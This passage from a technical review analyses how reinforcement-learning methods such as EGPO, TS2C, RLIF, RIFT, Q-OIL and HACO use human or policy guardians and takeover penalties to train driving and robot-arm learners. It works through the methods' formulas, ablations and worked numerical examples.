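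The learner is a soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that pays the policy a small bonus for staying random, so that it keeps trying different actions. Its critic trains by temporal-difference learning on all the stored steps, whoever was driving. The critic never sees where the learner's rejected actions would have led, so EGPO adds a *conservative loss*, which applies only to states from takeovers:

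$$\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\mathcal E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big),\qquad \beta=3.$$

Suppose that near the kerb the critic gives the learner's "keep right" a value of 12 and the guardian's "steer left" a value of 10. The conservative loss is then $3\times(12-10)=6$, and training reduces it by lowering the first value and raising the second. Because this lowers the value of rejected proposals, the loss is itself a mild takeover penalty.

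The explicit penalty comes from the takeover critic $Q^{\text{int}}$. The learner minimises

$$-Q(s,a)+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)-C\big),$$

where the middle term is the randomness bonus and $C$ is the limit on takeovers per episode. Because $C$ is a constant, it has no direct effect on which action the learner prefers. It matters only through $\lambda$.

The cost is 1 for every step under the guardian's control, and not just for the takeover onset, so one long takeover isn't cheap.

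It is less clear which action the penalty applies to. During a takeover the stored action appears to be the guardian's, so the takeover critic's formula, read literally, penalizes the guardian's correction instead of the learner's proposed action. The formula would still penalize the learner's earlier actions that led to the takeover, and the conservative loss lowers the value of the proposed action itself. The penalty may therefore discourage the actions leading up to a takeover more than the rejected action.

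### Setting the multiplier

After each round of training, EGPO sets $\lambda$ with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The published settings are a limit of 20 and gains of 5, 0.01 and 0.1. Let $\delta_i$ be the average number of takeover steps per episode in round $i$, minus 20. In discrete form, the update is

$$\lambda_i = 5\,\delta_i + 0.01\sum_{j\le i}\delta_j + 0.1\,(\delta_i-\delta_{i-1}),$$

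with negative results replaced by zero. Suppose takeovers average 70 steps in the first round and 60 in the second. The excess is then 40, the accumulated excess is 90 and the change is −10, so

$$\lambda = 200+0.9-1=199.9 .$$

The table continues this invented example into two later rounds.

| Takeover steps (previous round) | Accumulated excess | Proportional part | Integral part | Derivative part | Multiplier |
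|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (70) | 90 | 200 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 199.9 |
| 22 (24) | 600 | 10 | 6.0 | −0.2 | 15.8 |
| 15 (16) | 590 | −25 | 5.9 | −0.1 | 0 |

A multiplier of 200 is very large relative to the reward. The 200,000 steps of an EGPO run correspond to about 11 hours of driving, so a step lasts about 0.2 seconds, and at the learner's average speed of 27.5 km/h the car covers about 1.5 metres per step. If a metre of progress earns one point, an action that adds 0.01 expected takeover steps is penalised 2 points, more than the roughly 1.5 points the car earns in a step. The task reward therefore has little effect early in training. The multiplier falls to zero when the number of takeover steps is a few below the limit, leaving only the reward. With these gains the controller acts almost like an on-off switch at 20 takeover steps per episode, or about four seconds of help.

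The formula contains no normalization and no cap on $\lambda$, and neither appears in the README of the official code release, UCLA-DriveX's *Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO)*. A working program could still contain both. OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, has settings for normalization and a maximum penalty in its own version of the controller. A cap of 50, for example, would change the first row of the table. Dividing the reward and the penalty by the same number would change the size of the training steps, but the penalty for a takeover would still be equivalent to losing 200 points of reward.

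The limit in the optimisation problem and the limit in the controller are also not the same quantity. The problem, as Peng and colleagues state it, discounts later takeovers, and the controller's error doesn't. At the learner's speed, a route of around 370 metres takes about 250 steps. Suppose the learner drives the first 150 alone and needs the guardian for the last 100. With their discount factor of 0.99, the discounted count is

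$$\sum_{t=150}^{249}0.99^t\approx 14,$$

which is within the limit of 20. The controller counts 100, five times the limit, and its proportional part alone sets the price at 400. Since the controller determines $\lambda$, the undiscounted count is the one that governs training. That is probably the better choice for reducing reliance, because help at the end of a route is still help, but it means that EGPO is solving a stricter problem than the one it writes down.

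Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) introduced this kind of controller in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They show that under the ordinary update, which control theory classes as integral control, the learner and multiplier oscillate like a weight on a spring, with the multiplier about a quarter of a cycle behind the violations. The proportional term damps these oscillations. In tests on simulated robots among hazards, the controller greatly reduced violations during training. Stooke and colleagues also proposed a way to make tuning independent of the units of reward and cost. Peng and colleagues don't mention using it, so their gains of 5, 0.01 and 0.1 may not suit a simulator that scores progress differently.

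The EGPO paper mistakenly equates the ordinary update with the controller's proportional term in one sentence, but correctly calls it integral control elsewhere in the same paragraph. EGPO gives the proportional term far more weight than the integral term, since the same excess would have to persist for 500 rounds before the integral term matched the proportional one.

### The main result

Peng and colleagues trained EGPO in MetaDrive on 100 scenes and tested it without the guardian on 50 others. They ran each experiment with five different random seeds. The task reward covered only progress and arrival, so the learner never received a direct penalty for crashing.

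| Policy | Success rate in test | Safety cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian itself | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 1.26 ± 0.57 |
| EGPO | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning on the guardian's recorded driving | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.30 |
| Soft actor-critic with a multiplier on crashes (SAC-Lagrangian) | 0.65 ± 0.14 | 2.21 ± 1.08 |
| Plain imitation of the guardian | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 0.13 ± 0.17 |

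The learner reached its destination about as often as the guardian did and had fewer crashes. The ranges for crashes overlap, so the second finding is weaker. If it is real, it may be because the switch rule rejects the guardian's own rare actions when the learner proposes them, so the learner copies only the guardian's usual driving. Plain imitation was safer still, but it drove at only 15 km/h and often failed to arrive.

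The main comparison, EGPO's 0.85 against SAC-Lagrangian's 0.65, provides little evidence about takeover penalties. SAC-Lagrangian had no guardian, and its multiplier penalized crashes rather than takeovers. The comparison therefore tests the guardian, demonstrations and takeover limit together against a learner with none of them. Conservative Q-learning is a closer match because it learned from 250,000 steps of the guardian's driving with the same kind of conservative loss, but never drove during data collection. EGPO beat it by 13 percentage points. This suggests that practice under supervision helps beyond demonstrations alone, but it doesn't show which part of the supervision is responsible.

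EGPO's speed also depends on the guardian having been trained beforehand. A full run takes about 200,000 steps, only slightly more than one of the batches used to train the guardian. Someone without a guardian has to train one first, and may then have little use for a second policy that drives equally well. The experiment makes most sense with the trained policy as a stand-in for a human guardian, to save human labor.

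Peng and colleagues also tried a human guardian on a small scale. One person supervised training on a single map and took over by pressing a paddle on the steering wheel. After 15,000 steps the learner succeeded in 90 per cent of its test episodes, while SAC-Lagrangian took 185,000 steps to reach 94 per cent. The safety cost accumulated during training was about 6 with the human guardian and 452 with SAC-Lagrangian. The reported spread of 0.300 around the success rate of 0.900 is exactly the standard deviation of single pass-or-fail episodes at that rate, so it describes variation between test drives, not between repeated training runs. Because the experiment used only one map, it also can't show how the policy would do on new roads.

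### Removing one part at a time

An *ablation* removes or replaces one component of a method and leaves the rest unchanged. The ablations of EGPO are far more informative about the penalty than the main result is.

| Change to EGPO | Success rate in test | Safety cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.35 |
| No conservative loss | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.54 |
| No task reward | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.26 |
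| No PID controller for the multiplier | 0.67 ± 0.10 | 0.59 ± 0.40 |
| Distance-based switch rule | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.60 |
| No takeover limit | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Without the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent in training and the learner drove straight for the edge of the road. In the unguarded tests, the learner left the road every time, after earning about a tenth of the usual reward. The reported spread is zero, so a single unlucky run does not explain the result. EGPO needs some form of takeover penalty.

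It is unclear whether a different algorithm would need the penalty. EGPO's collapse may come from the critic overestimating untried actions, or from the conservative loss making the places where takeovers happen look valuable. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) describes a version of the first problem outside driving, in a method that executes either an expert's action or the learner's, whichever the critic rates higher. Where the critic keeps rating the expert's action higher, it receives no new evidence about the learner's action, yet the learner continues to train on the critic's estimate of it. On a task of controlling water levels in four tanks, this method scored 239.4, slightly worse than the 243.1 of a learner with no expert, and the paper attributes the difference to the critic's missing data. The effect is small and the task had no takeover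 penalties, so the result makes the first explanation more credible but does not show that overestimation caused EGPO's collapse.

Peng and colleagues removed the limit and the conservative loss only one at a time. Removing both would test whether the limit mainly corrects a problem that the conservative loss causes. If it does, the learner should drive tolerably without either. If the learner still headed for the kerb, the conservative loss would not be the cause. Removing the conservative loss alone seems to make little difference. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs, the difference between 0.85 and 0.80 is only slightly larger than its standard error.

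The run without the PID controller kept a limit and changed only how the multiplier $\lambda$ was updated. Success fell from 0.85 to 0.67, much more than the noise, and Peng and colleagues report highly unstable training. Crashes hardly changed, so the extra failures were mostly cars that didn't reach their destination. This is the paper's best evidence that the way $\lambda$ changes during training affects driving performance. It doesn't identify a good value, though, because both versions kept changing $\lambda$ and the paper doesn't compare them with a fixed multiplier.

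With the task reward set to zero, the policy could learn only from takeovers and the guardian's demonstrations, yet it succeeded in 79 per cent of its tests. The best imitation method reached 66 per cent. With this particular guardian, avoiding takeovers is almost the same as driving, because the guardian assigns a low probability to standing still when it would itself drive on. This also explains why EGPO still works with a multiplier of 200. A penalty that large would be dangerous if the policy could avoid it by parking, but here the actions that avoid it are mostly good driving.

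With the distance-based switch, the guardian took over only when the car came too close to another vehicle or to the road boundary, and success fell to 0.57. Peng and colleagues conclude that no list of rules covers every dangerous situation. The low score could also be due, partly or entirely, to the limit of 20, which may not have suited this switch. A distance rule produces a different number of takeovers from a probability rule, even for the same driving, so the same limit may become much looser or much tighter.

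### How strict the guardian should be

Peng and colleagues also varied the confidence level $\eta$ and found that performance declined as it rose above 0.05. A higher $\eta$ makes the guardian stricter, which improves EGPO's bound on training risk but limits how much the learner can explore.

At $\eta=0$ the guardian accepts every action, so there are no takeovers or demonstrations, the multiplier has no effect, and EGPO becomes ordinary soft actor-critic. At $\eta=1$ the guardian rejects every action and does all the driving. The controller then counts 250 takeover steps in a 250-step episode and sets $\lambda$ to at least $5\times 230=1150$. The accumulated excess raises $\lambda$ slightly more each round, and the learner cannot lower it.

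Peng and colleagues say that the large multiplier damages training but don't explain how. A likely cause is error in the takeover critic. Every proposal leads to a takeover, so all actions have the same true takeover cost, and a perfect critic would give the learner no reason to prefer one to another. But a real critic makes small errors, and an error of 0.01 takeover steps, multiplied by 1,150, outweighs several steps of progress. The learner then ends up choosing actions based on the critic's errors. A milder form of this can occur with any guardian that takes over regardless of what the learner proposes.

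Strictness also interacts with the limit. Suppose, for example, that the guardian's steering and throttle each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. The rule then compares $\eta$ with a probability density that peaks at about 1.77. At $\eta=0.05$ the guardian accepts anything within about 2.7 standard deviations of its preferred action. It would reject about 3 per cent of its own actions if the learner proposed them, or 7 takeover steps in a 250-step episode. At $\eta=0.2$ it would reject about 11 per cent, or 28 steps.

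So at the higher setting, a learner that copied the guardian perfectly would still exceed the limit of 20, and the controller would keep raising the penalty. The learner could meet the limit by being less random than the guardian, but soft actor-critic rewards it for staying random. Part of the decline at high $\eta$ may therefore come from a limit that has become too tight. With a peak density of 1.77, even $\eta=1$ wouldn't reject every action, contrary to what Peng and colleagues assume. A value of $\eta$ is therefore hard to carry over from one guardian to another.

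### What made takeovers fall

In the published training curves, takeovers start high and then decline. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the learner acquiring basic driving skills and choosing actions that the guardian accepts. The takeover penalty encourages such actions, but so do the conservative loss, which raises the value of the guardian's own actions, and the task reward, since a policy that learns to make progress will often agree with a guardian that already does. Takeovers also fell in HG-DAgger, which had no takeover penalty.

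The ablation shows that the decline doesn't occur without the limit, but the curve doesn't show how much of the decline the penalty produces. A sweep of $C$ would help establish that. If runs with limits of 5, 20 and 80 settled near 5, 20 and 80 takeover steps, the penalty would be controlling how much help the learner uses. If all three settled at around 5, the learner would be coming to need little help whatever the limit. The unguarded success rates from the same runs would show how a tight or loose limit affects driving. Peng and colleagues report no sweep of $C$, so the only published justification for the value of 20 is that it worked.

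### Later reruns

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) reran EGPO as a baseline in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*. Three of the five authors had worked on EGPO, so the rerun is not an independent check. They again used MetaDrive with 100 training and 50 test scenes, and ran four random seeds.

In this rerun, EGPO's takeover rate stayed high, whereas in 2021 it had fallen during training. The guardians were different, and some were deliberately poor, but Xue and colleagues attribute the high rate to the switch rule, under which the guardian takes over whenever the learner acts differently. In their example, the learner is behind a slow vehicle and proposes to overtake, while the more cautious guardian would stay behind. The guardian takes over, although overtaking would have earned more reward. With a takeover penalty, the learner then learns to stay behind.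 Under EGPO's rule, the penalty reduces disagreement with the guardian, which reduces bad driving only to the extent that the guardian is right.

Their own method, teacher-student shared control (TS2C), changes the switch rule. The guardian takes over when its estimated return exceeds the learner's by more than a set margin, or when the value estimates are too uncertain. TS2C's takeover penalty is simpler than EGPO's and subtracts a fixed $\lambda$ from the reward of the step just before a takeover. TS2C's takeover rate dropped quickly once the learner began to drive. Because the two methods differ in both the rule and the penalty, the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. The overtaking example does make the rule a plausible main cause.

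Xue and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to want fewer takeovers. Let $d_b$ and $d_L$ describe how often guarded driving and the learner alone visit each state. They prove that

$$\lVert d_b-d_L\rVert_1 \le \frac{w\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E\,\lVert \pi_G-\pi_L\rVert_1 ,$$

where $w$ is the takeover rate, with more weight on states where the two policies differ more. A lower rate means that the learner trains on roads and positions more like those it will meet alone. The left side can't exceed 2, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so the bound is useful only when takeovers are rare or the policies are already similar. If the average difference between the policies is 0.2, a weighted rate of 5 per cent gives a bound of 0.99, and a rate of 50 per cent gives 9.9, which rules out nothing.

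The rerun also covered three simulated robotics tasks. EGPO was the best method on a pendulum task but did poorly on two walking tasks, so its success in MetaDrive may be partly due to the driving task itself or to settings that suit driving.

More recent studies with trained guardians mostly make other comparisons. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) used a guardian trained for 20 million steps and compared its method with human-AI copilot optimization and proxy value propagation, among others, but not with EGPO. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) made similar comparisons in MetaDrive. Its guardian takes over for the next ten steps if the car's predicted path includes a crash, a departure from the road or a speed that is too low. Under the speed condition, parking triggers a takeover, but the learner does not have to match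 the guardian's every action.

Berthelot and colleagues complain that researchers introduced each method for learning from a callable expert on different tasks and with a different expert, with no common benchmark. Their own benchmark covers five such methods on four tasks but omits EGPO. A sweep of EGPO's limit $C$ would be a smaller project. Five values with five seeds each would take 25 runs, and Peng and colleagues ran eight at a time on one consumer graphics card.

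## Experiments with weak guardians and badly timed takeovers

The guardian in EGPO's main experiment drove well, so the actions it rejected were probably worse than its own. People and half-trained policies are less reliable guardians. They sometimes replace a good action (a *false alarm*) and sometimes let a mistake pass (a *missed error*). Under a takeover penalty, a false alarm makes a good action look bad, and a missed error brings no penalty.

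Suppose the guardian takes over from good actions with probability $f$ and misses bad ones with probability $m$. The average penalty is then $\lambda f$ for a good action and $\lambda(1-m)$ for a bad one, a difference of

$$\lambda(1-f-m).$$

With $f=0.1$ and $m=0.3$, the difference in penalty between good and bad driving is 60 per cent of its nominal size. Purely random errors weaken the penalty but don't reverse it as long as $f+m$ is below 1.

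Errors that follow a pattern do more damage. If the guardian takes over needlessly at every junction, the learner is penalised for turning however well it turns, and more training data won't correct this. False alarms can also lead the policy to keep the car parked again. Suppose driving earns 1.5 points per step, and the guardian takes over needlessly in 5 per cent of steps while the car is moving but never while it is parked. Driving then loses $0.05\lambda$ per step, and parking becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ exceeds 30.

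### EGPO with weaker guardians

Peng and colleagues also trained EGPO learners under two weaker guardians, saved partway through the original guardian's training. One succeeded in 60 per cent of its tests and the other in 30 per cent. The paper gives only training curves for these runs. Better guardians led to fewer crashes during training and to learners with higher returns. The difference in crashes is unsurprising, since the guardian does much of the early driving. Peng and colleagues conjecture that returns differed because immature guardians produce "chaotic intervention signals" that confuse the learner's exploration.

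Bad timing is a plausible explanation, but a weak guardian also gives worse demonstrations, and EGPO's conservative loss raises the value of whatever the guardian does. These runs can't separate the effects of bad timing from those of bad driving. An experiment could separate them by letting one policy decide when to take over and another drive during the takeover.

An immature guardian may not take over too often. EGPO's guardian rejects only improbable actions, so one that is still very random rejects little and would miss errors rather than raise false alarms. If its steering and throttle each have a standard deviation of 1, its probability density peaks at about 0.16, and at $\eta=0.05$ it accepts anything within about 1.5 of its preferred action. On a scale from −1 to 1, that covers every possible action when the preferred one is in the middle.

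Xue and colleagues found the opposite problem when they reran EGPO, which performed very poorly with a guardian trained by soft actor-critic instead of PPO. They attribute this to the new guardian being less random, which made it assign a low probability to more of the learner's actions and take over more often. The takeover rate under EGPO's switch rule therefore partly reflects how random the guardian is, which has little to do with whether it drives better than the learner.

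### Taking over on estimated value

TS2C, the shared-control method of Xue and colleagues, avoids this by comparing expected returns. Write $Q^G(s,a)$ for the return if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the guardian drives from then on, and $V^G(s)$ for the return if the guardian drives from the start. The guardian takes over when

$$V^G(s)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_L}\big[Q^G(s,a)\big]>\varepsilon,$$

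where $\pi_L$ is the learner's policy and $\varepsilon$ is a margin, set to 1.2 in the driving experiments. Ten networks estimate $Q^G$ from 50,000 steps of the guardian's driving, with noise added so that the data covers more situations. Strong disagreement among the ten estimates counts as uncertainty and also triggers a takeover.

A weak guardian can be useful under this rule, since it only has to recognise when an action will be harmful. But $Q^G$ doesn't include the value of a completed overtake. It covers one action by the learner followed by the guardian's driving, and a cautious guardian would drop back behind the slow vehicle instead of finishing the manoeuvre. The learner can overtake because the loss from each step is smaller than the margin, so a tight margin could block the overtake just as EGPO's rule does.

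Xue and colleagues prove a lower limit on the return of guarded driving, $J_b$, relative to the guardian's own return $J_G$:

$$J_b \ge J_G-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Every action that the guardian accepts loses at most $\varepsilon$ by the guardian's valuation, and the guardian's own actions lose nothing on average. Adding up the discounted losses gives the bound. The main text has a slightly tighter version that accounts for the steps the guardian drives. With $\varepsilon=1.2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the permitted loss is 120 points. If a step of driving earns about 1.5 points, a whole drive has a discounted value of at most about 150, so guarded driving could lose most of its value and still satisfy the bound.

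They also offer a theorem to explain why a rule like EGPO's holds the learner to the guardian's level. Under such a rule, guarded driving can't beat the guardian by more than

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-w)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{H-\varepsilon'},$$

where $w$ is the weighted takeover rate, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward for a step, $H$ the guardian's average randomness and $\varepsilon'$ the rule's threshold. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, while no policy at all can earn more than $100R_{\max}$. The ceiling has no effect unless $(1-w)\sqrt{H-\varepsilon'}$ is below about 0.007. The overtaking example explains the problem much better than the theorem does.

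The experiments are more convincing. Xue and colleagues saved guardians of high, medium and low ability from different stages of PPO training. TS2C's learners reached similar returns under all three within 200,000 steps, and surpassed the weaker guardians in tests on new roads. Learners stayed close to the level of the medium and low guardians under EGPO and under Importance Advising, an older method in which the guardian takes over where the choice of action matters most. TS2C also had fewer safety violations in training than either method.

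TS2C's learner receives the task reward, so it could have surpassed a weak guardian through ordinary trial and error alone. But TS2C with the medium guardian earned more reward in tests than unguarded soft actor-critic and had a lower training cost, so even a mediocre guardian helped.

TS2C's takeover penalty enters through its critic, which trains towards the target

$$r-\lambda I(s')+\gamma Q(s',a'),$$

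leaving out the bonus for randomness. Here $I(s')$ is 1 if the guardian takes over in the next state. The next action $a'$ comes from the behaviour policy, much as in Empirical Sarsa, so without a penalty the learner could come to favour places where the guardian drives well.

Because the penalty falls on the step before a takeover, the learner can lose reward for approaching a difficult junction even if it is on the only route. Xue and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which is less than the roughly 1.5 points for a step of progress, so the learner still has good reason to go through the junction. With a much larger penalty, it might learn to stop before the junction.

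In their ablation, Xue and colleagues found the takeover penalty important to TS2C's performance. They show this only in curves and report no results for a range of penalty sizes, so the ablation supports using a penalty but doesn't show how large it should be. TS2C also performed poorly when they gave it an action-based switch rule like EGPO's. EGPO's trouble with weak guardians therefore more likely comes from its switch rule than from the difference in penalties.

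### Takeovers as the only reward

RLIF depends on the guardian's timing far more than TS2C does, because RLIF's learner receives no task reward. A takeover at step $t$ gives the previous action, $a_{t-1}$, a reward of −1, and all other steps earn 0. After taking over, the guardian may drive for a few steps before handing back control. An existing off-policy algorithm trains on all the data, including the guardian's driving.

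The simulated guardian in *RLIF* has two separate parts: a policy $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ that drives during takeovers and a value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$ that decides when they occur. This reflects the fact that people can often recognise a mistake that they couldn't correct well themselves. The guardian takes over with probability $\beta$ when

$$Q^{\text{ref}}\big(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s)\big)>Q^{\text{ref}}\big(s,\pi_L(s)\big)+\delta,$$

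and with probability $1-\beta$ otherwise. The experiments used a $\beta$ of about 0.95, which means 5 per cent false alarms and 5 per cent missed errors. By the earlier formula, the penalty keeps 90 per cent of its strength, so this is a mild test of random noise.

The theory bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible return $V^*$:

$$\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

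$V^{\text{ref}}$ is the return of the policy behind the guardian's judgement, $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the return of the guardian's driving, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with them. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only $V^*-V^{\text{exp}}$. A guardian with good judgement who drives poorly should therefore limit an imitator's return but not RLIF's.

*RLIF* concludes that its method is at least as good as DAgger, but this doesn't follow from comparing upper bounds on their losses. A method with a smaller upper bound can still have a larger loss. RLIF's bound also may not be the smaller one, because its $\epsilon$ is the larger of two disagreement rates. The proof assumes that the guardian compares the learner with the reference policy. The simulated guardian instead compares the learner's driving with its own, so if it would choose a bad action, it tolerates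 an equally bad proposal from the learner.

The simulated tasks were turning a pen in a robotic hand and making two simple robots walk and hop. In the results selected here, the pen scores are success rates, and in the other two tasks a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

| Task, with the guardian's own score | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
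| Pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper, 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper, 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With value-based takeovers, RLIF's learner far surpassed a guardian that could barely walk or hop. But the comparison with HG-DAgger and DAgger favours RLIF, because its takeovers carried information from a good value function, while theirs depended only on how much the learner's action differed from the weak guardian's. With random takeovers, RLIF averaged 35 and HG-DAgger 38 on the pen task, and both averaged 67 on the walker. RLIF kept a clear lead only on the hopper, with 91 against 51.

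The hopper result under random takeovers is also odd because the learner scored 75 with a guardian that scored 15, even though random timing gives no information about the learner's mistakes. One likely reason is that training began with 50 expert demonstrations, all with a reward of 0, the highest that RLIF gives. Plain imitation of those demonstrations scored 65. On the walker, random takeovers left the learner at the weak guardian's level, so the value-based timing accounts for nearly all of the improvement there.

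*RLIF* also varies the guardian's timing and its skill at the task separately, which EGPO's weak-guardian runs did not. With a walker guardian that scored 20, the learner scored 103 when the value function used to time takeovers came from strong data, 67 when it came from mediocre data and 34 when it came from poor data. With a guardian that scored 110, the learner scored 109, 86 and 79, though the last score varied by 50 points either way. Good timing almost made up for the guardian's lack of skill, but a skilled guardian only partly offset bad timing.

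A person used a 3D mouse to supervise a real robot arm on two tasks. The learner inserted a peg in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. It unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of trials after seven rounds. This shows that a person's timing can be good enough, at least on short tasks where the learner starts with a few demonstrations.

*RLIF* includes no driving experiment and uses driving only as an example, in which a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that imitates the driver learns to brake late, while a policy penalized for the takeover may learn to avoid the situation.

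### Weaker, later and noisier takeovers

Pronovost and colleagues retested RLIF in simulation with guardians that only stopped the episode and gave no correction. They made the guardian more tolerant, delayed its stops by a fixed number of steps, and added false alarms and missed errors. RLIF performed worse with more tolerant guardians and with delayed stops. A delayed penalty may fall on a good correction by the learner, whose input doesn't show that a stop is already coming.

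Their alternative, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task. The learner's reward at each step is in effect

$$-\phi(s,a)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_0(s)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a stop and the second term charges the learner for departing from the prior. When several ways of acting all avoid stops, the learner therefore keeps to the one closest to what it could already do. RIFT held up under delay and consistently outperformed RLIF under both kinds of noise. The weight $\omega$ could vary by a factor of 10 or more with little loss.

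RIFT needs a prior with information that the stops don't provide. Pronovost and colleagues confirmed this by building a prior from the stops alone. That prior succeeded in almost half of its episodes, and RIFT barely improved it. Their experiments included no driving tasks or human participants, but the result suggests that a designer with a poorly timed guardian should add a task reward or demonstrations before raising the penalty.

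### Taste or error

A guardian that times its takeovers perfectly by its own standards may still penalize the wrong actions. When a cautious guardian rejects a safe overtake, the takeover penalty teaches the learner to follow the guardian's preferences. *RLIF* argues that the signal can be rough, because the timing of takeovers only has to correlate with how much worse the learner's actions are than the guardian's.

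The reply works for random errors, which average out, but not for a consistent preference, because a correlation is an average over all situations. Suppose a guardian judges 98 per cent of situations correctly but rejects every overtake. Its takeovers correlate strongly with value overall, yet the policy still learns never to overtake. The takeover rate and the crashes in an unguarded test can then both fall to zero, and the problem would show up only in travel time.

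Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. Relative to the best available action, the learner's actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times, so RLIF's simulated guardian would have predicted these takeovers badly. People tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while. Their corrections were often worse than what the learner eventually did, and sometimes just followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

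The differences in strategy support the objection about taste. The stalls partly support *RLIF*, since a robot that has stopped making progress is doing something wrong, even if no single action caused the problem. They also suggest that people would take over from a car that stayed parked. But a stalled robot arm is harmless, while a driving supervisor has to act before a crash, so the same people might time their takeovers quite differently in a car.

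Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated guardian that is more likely to take over when the estimated value has risen too little over the last $k$ steps. Tests with this guardian ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with people, while a guardian like RLIF's matched the human tests less closely. The comparison covered only six algorithms, and the researchers tuned the guardian on human data. Even so, anyone who uses a simulated guardian to choose a takeover penalty should check whether the choice holds with a different guardian.

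Two other recent methods for robot arms design the learning algorithm to handle inconsistent human operators. *GAINS* (2026) estimates the full distribution of returns for each action, because a tired operator may stop an action on one occasion and allow it on another. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) sets a separate limit for each state based on how uncertain the human's takeovers are, and reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed. Both methods should help with erratic guardians, but they have no uncertainty to detect when a guardian consistently rejects overtaking.

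Q-OIL itself adds a *bonus* to steps under human control, which looks like an invitation to provoke takeovers. In PVP's preliminary experiment, a similar reward taught the policy nothing. Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. One learns only the task reward, and the other is trained towards

$$r+b\,I+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

where $b$ is the bonus. Because the future term comes from the task critic, the bonus raises the value of the human's corrections but never reaches the actions that led to the takeover. With a single critic and $\gamma=0.99$, the action just before a takeover would inherit 99 per cent of the bonus. Teegavarapu and colleagues found this separation critical for stable training, and their method achieved 10 to 50 per cent higher success than its competitors in simulation and on real robots.

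## Experiments with a human guardian and an explicit takeover cost

Experiments with human guardians take up people's time, so they are small and researchers often run each version only once. The central experiment on takeover costs tested human-AI copilot optimization (HACO), which Li and colleagues designed as a successor to EGPO. They replaced the trained guardian with a person, removed the task reward, and used a fixed multiplier instead of EGPO's changing one.

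### How HACO trains the learner

One person sits at a steering wheel with pedals and watches the simulated car in real time. When the car is heading for danger or doing something pointless, the person presses a paddle beside the wheel and drives for a while.

The learner never receives a reward for progress or a penalty for crashing, so its critic has to get its sense of good driving from the takeovers. It minimises

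$$\big(y-Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2+I\,\big[Q(s,a_L)-Q(s,a_G)\big],\qquad y=\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big],$$

where the bracket works like EGPO's conservative loss, raising the value of the human's action and lowering that of the rejected one. The squared term is ordinary temporal-difference learning with the reward left out. The logarithm is the bonus for randomness that EGPO also uses, known as an entropy bonus. Li and colleagues included it because a learner that explores too little would rarely reach the high-value states, and their value would then hardly spread.

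The policy is trained to maximise

$$Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a),$$

so the takeover critic $Q^{\text{int}}$ has a fixed weight of one. That is less neutral than it looks, because a proxy value has no natural unit. In the published settings the bracket has a weight of 10, which the printed formula leaves out. If the critic were a table, the loss for the human's action would be $(Q-y)^2-10\,Q$, which is lowest at $Q=y+5$. The human's action would then be worth 5 more than temporal-difference learning alone would make it, while a takeover costs at most 2. With a weight of 1 on the bracket, the bonus would be only 0.5. Anyone who changes that weight therefore also changes the effective size of the takeover penalty, even if the penalty's own weight stays at one.

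### What the cost measures

HACO applies its cost only at the first step of a takeover. The cost is one minus the cosine similarity between the human's action and the learner's. Li and colleagues reason that the action the learner proposed at that step is the one that violated the human's intentions. In the invented cases below, each action is written as steering and then throttle, and negative throttle means braking.

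| Learner's action | Human's action | Cosine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.50) | (0.25, 0.55) | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| (0, 0.80) | (0.60, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0.80) | (0, −0.80) | −1 | 2 |
| (0.05, −0.10) | (0.50, −1.00) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.02, 0) | (−0.02, 0) | −1 | 2 |

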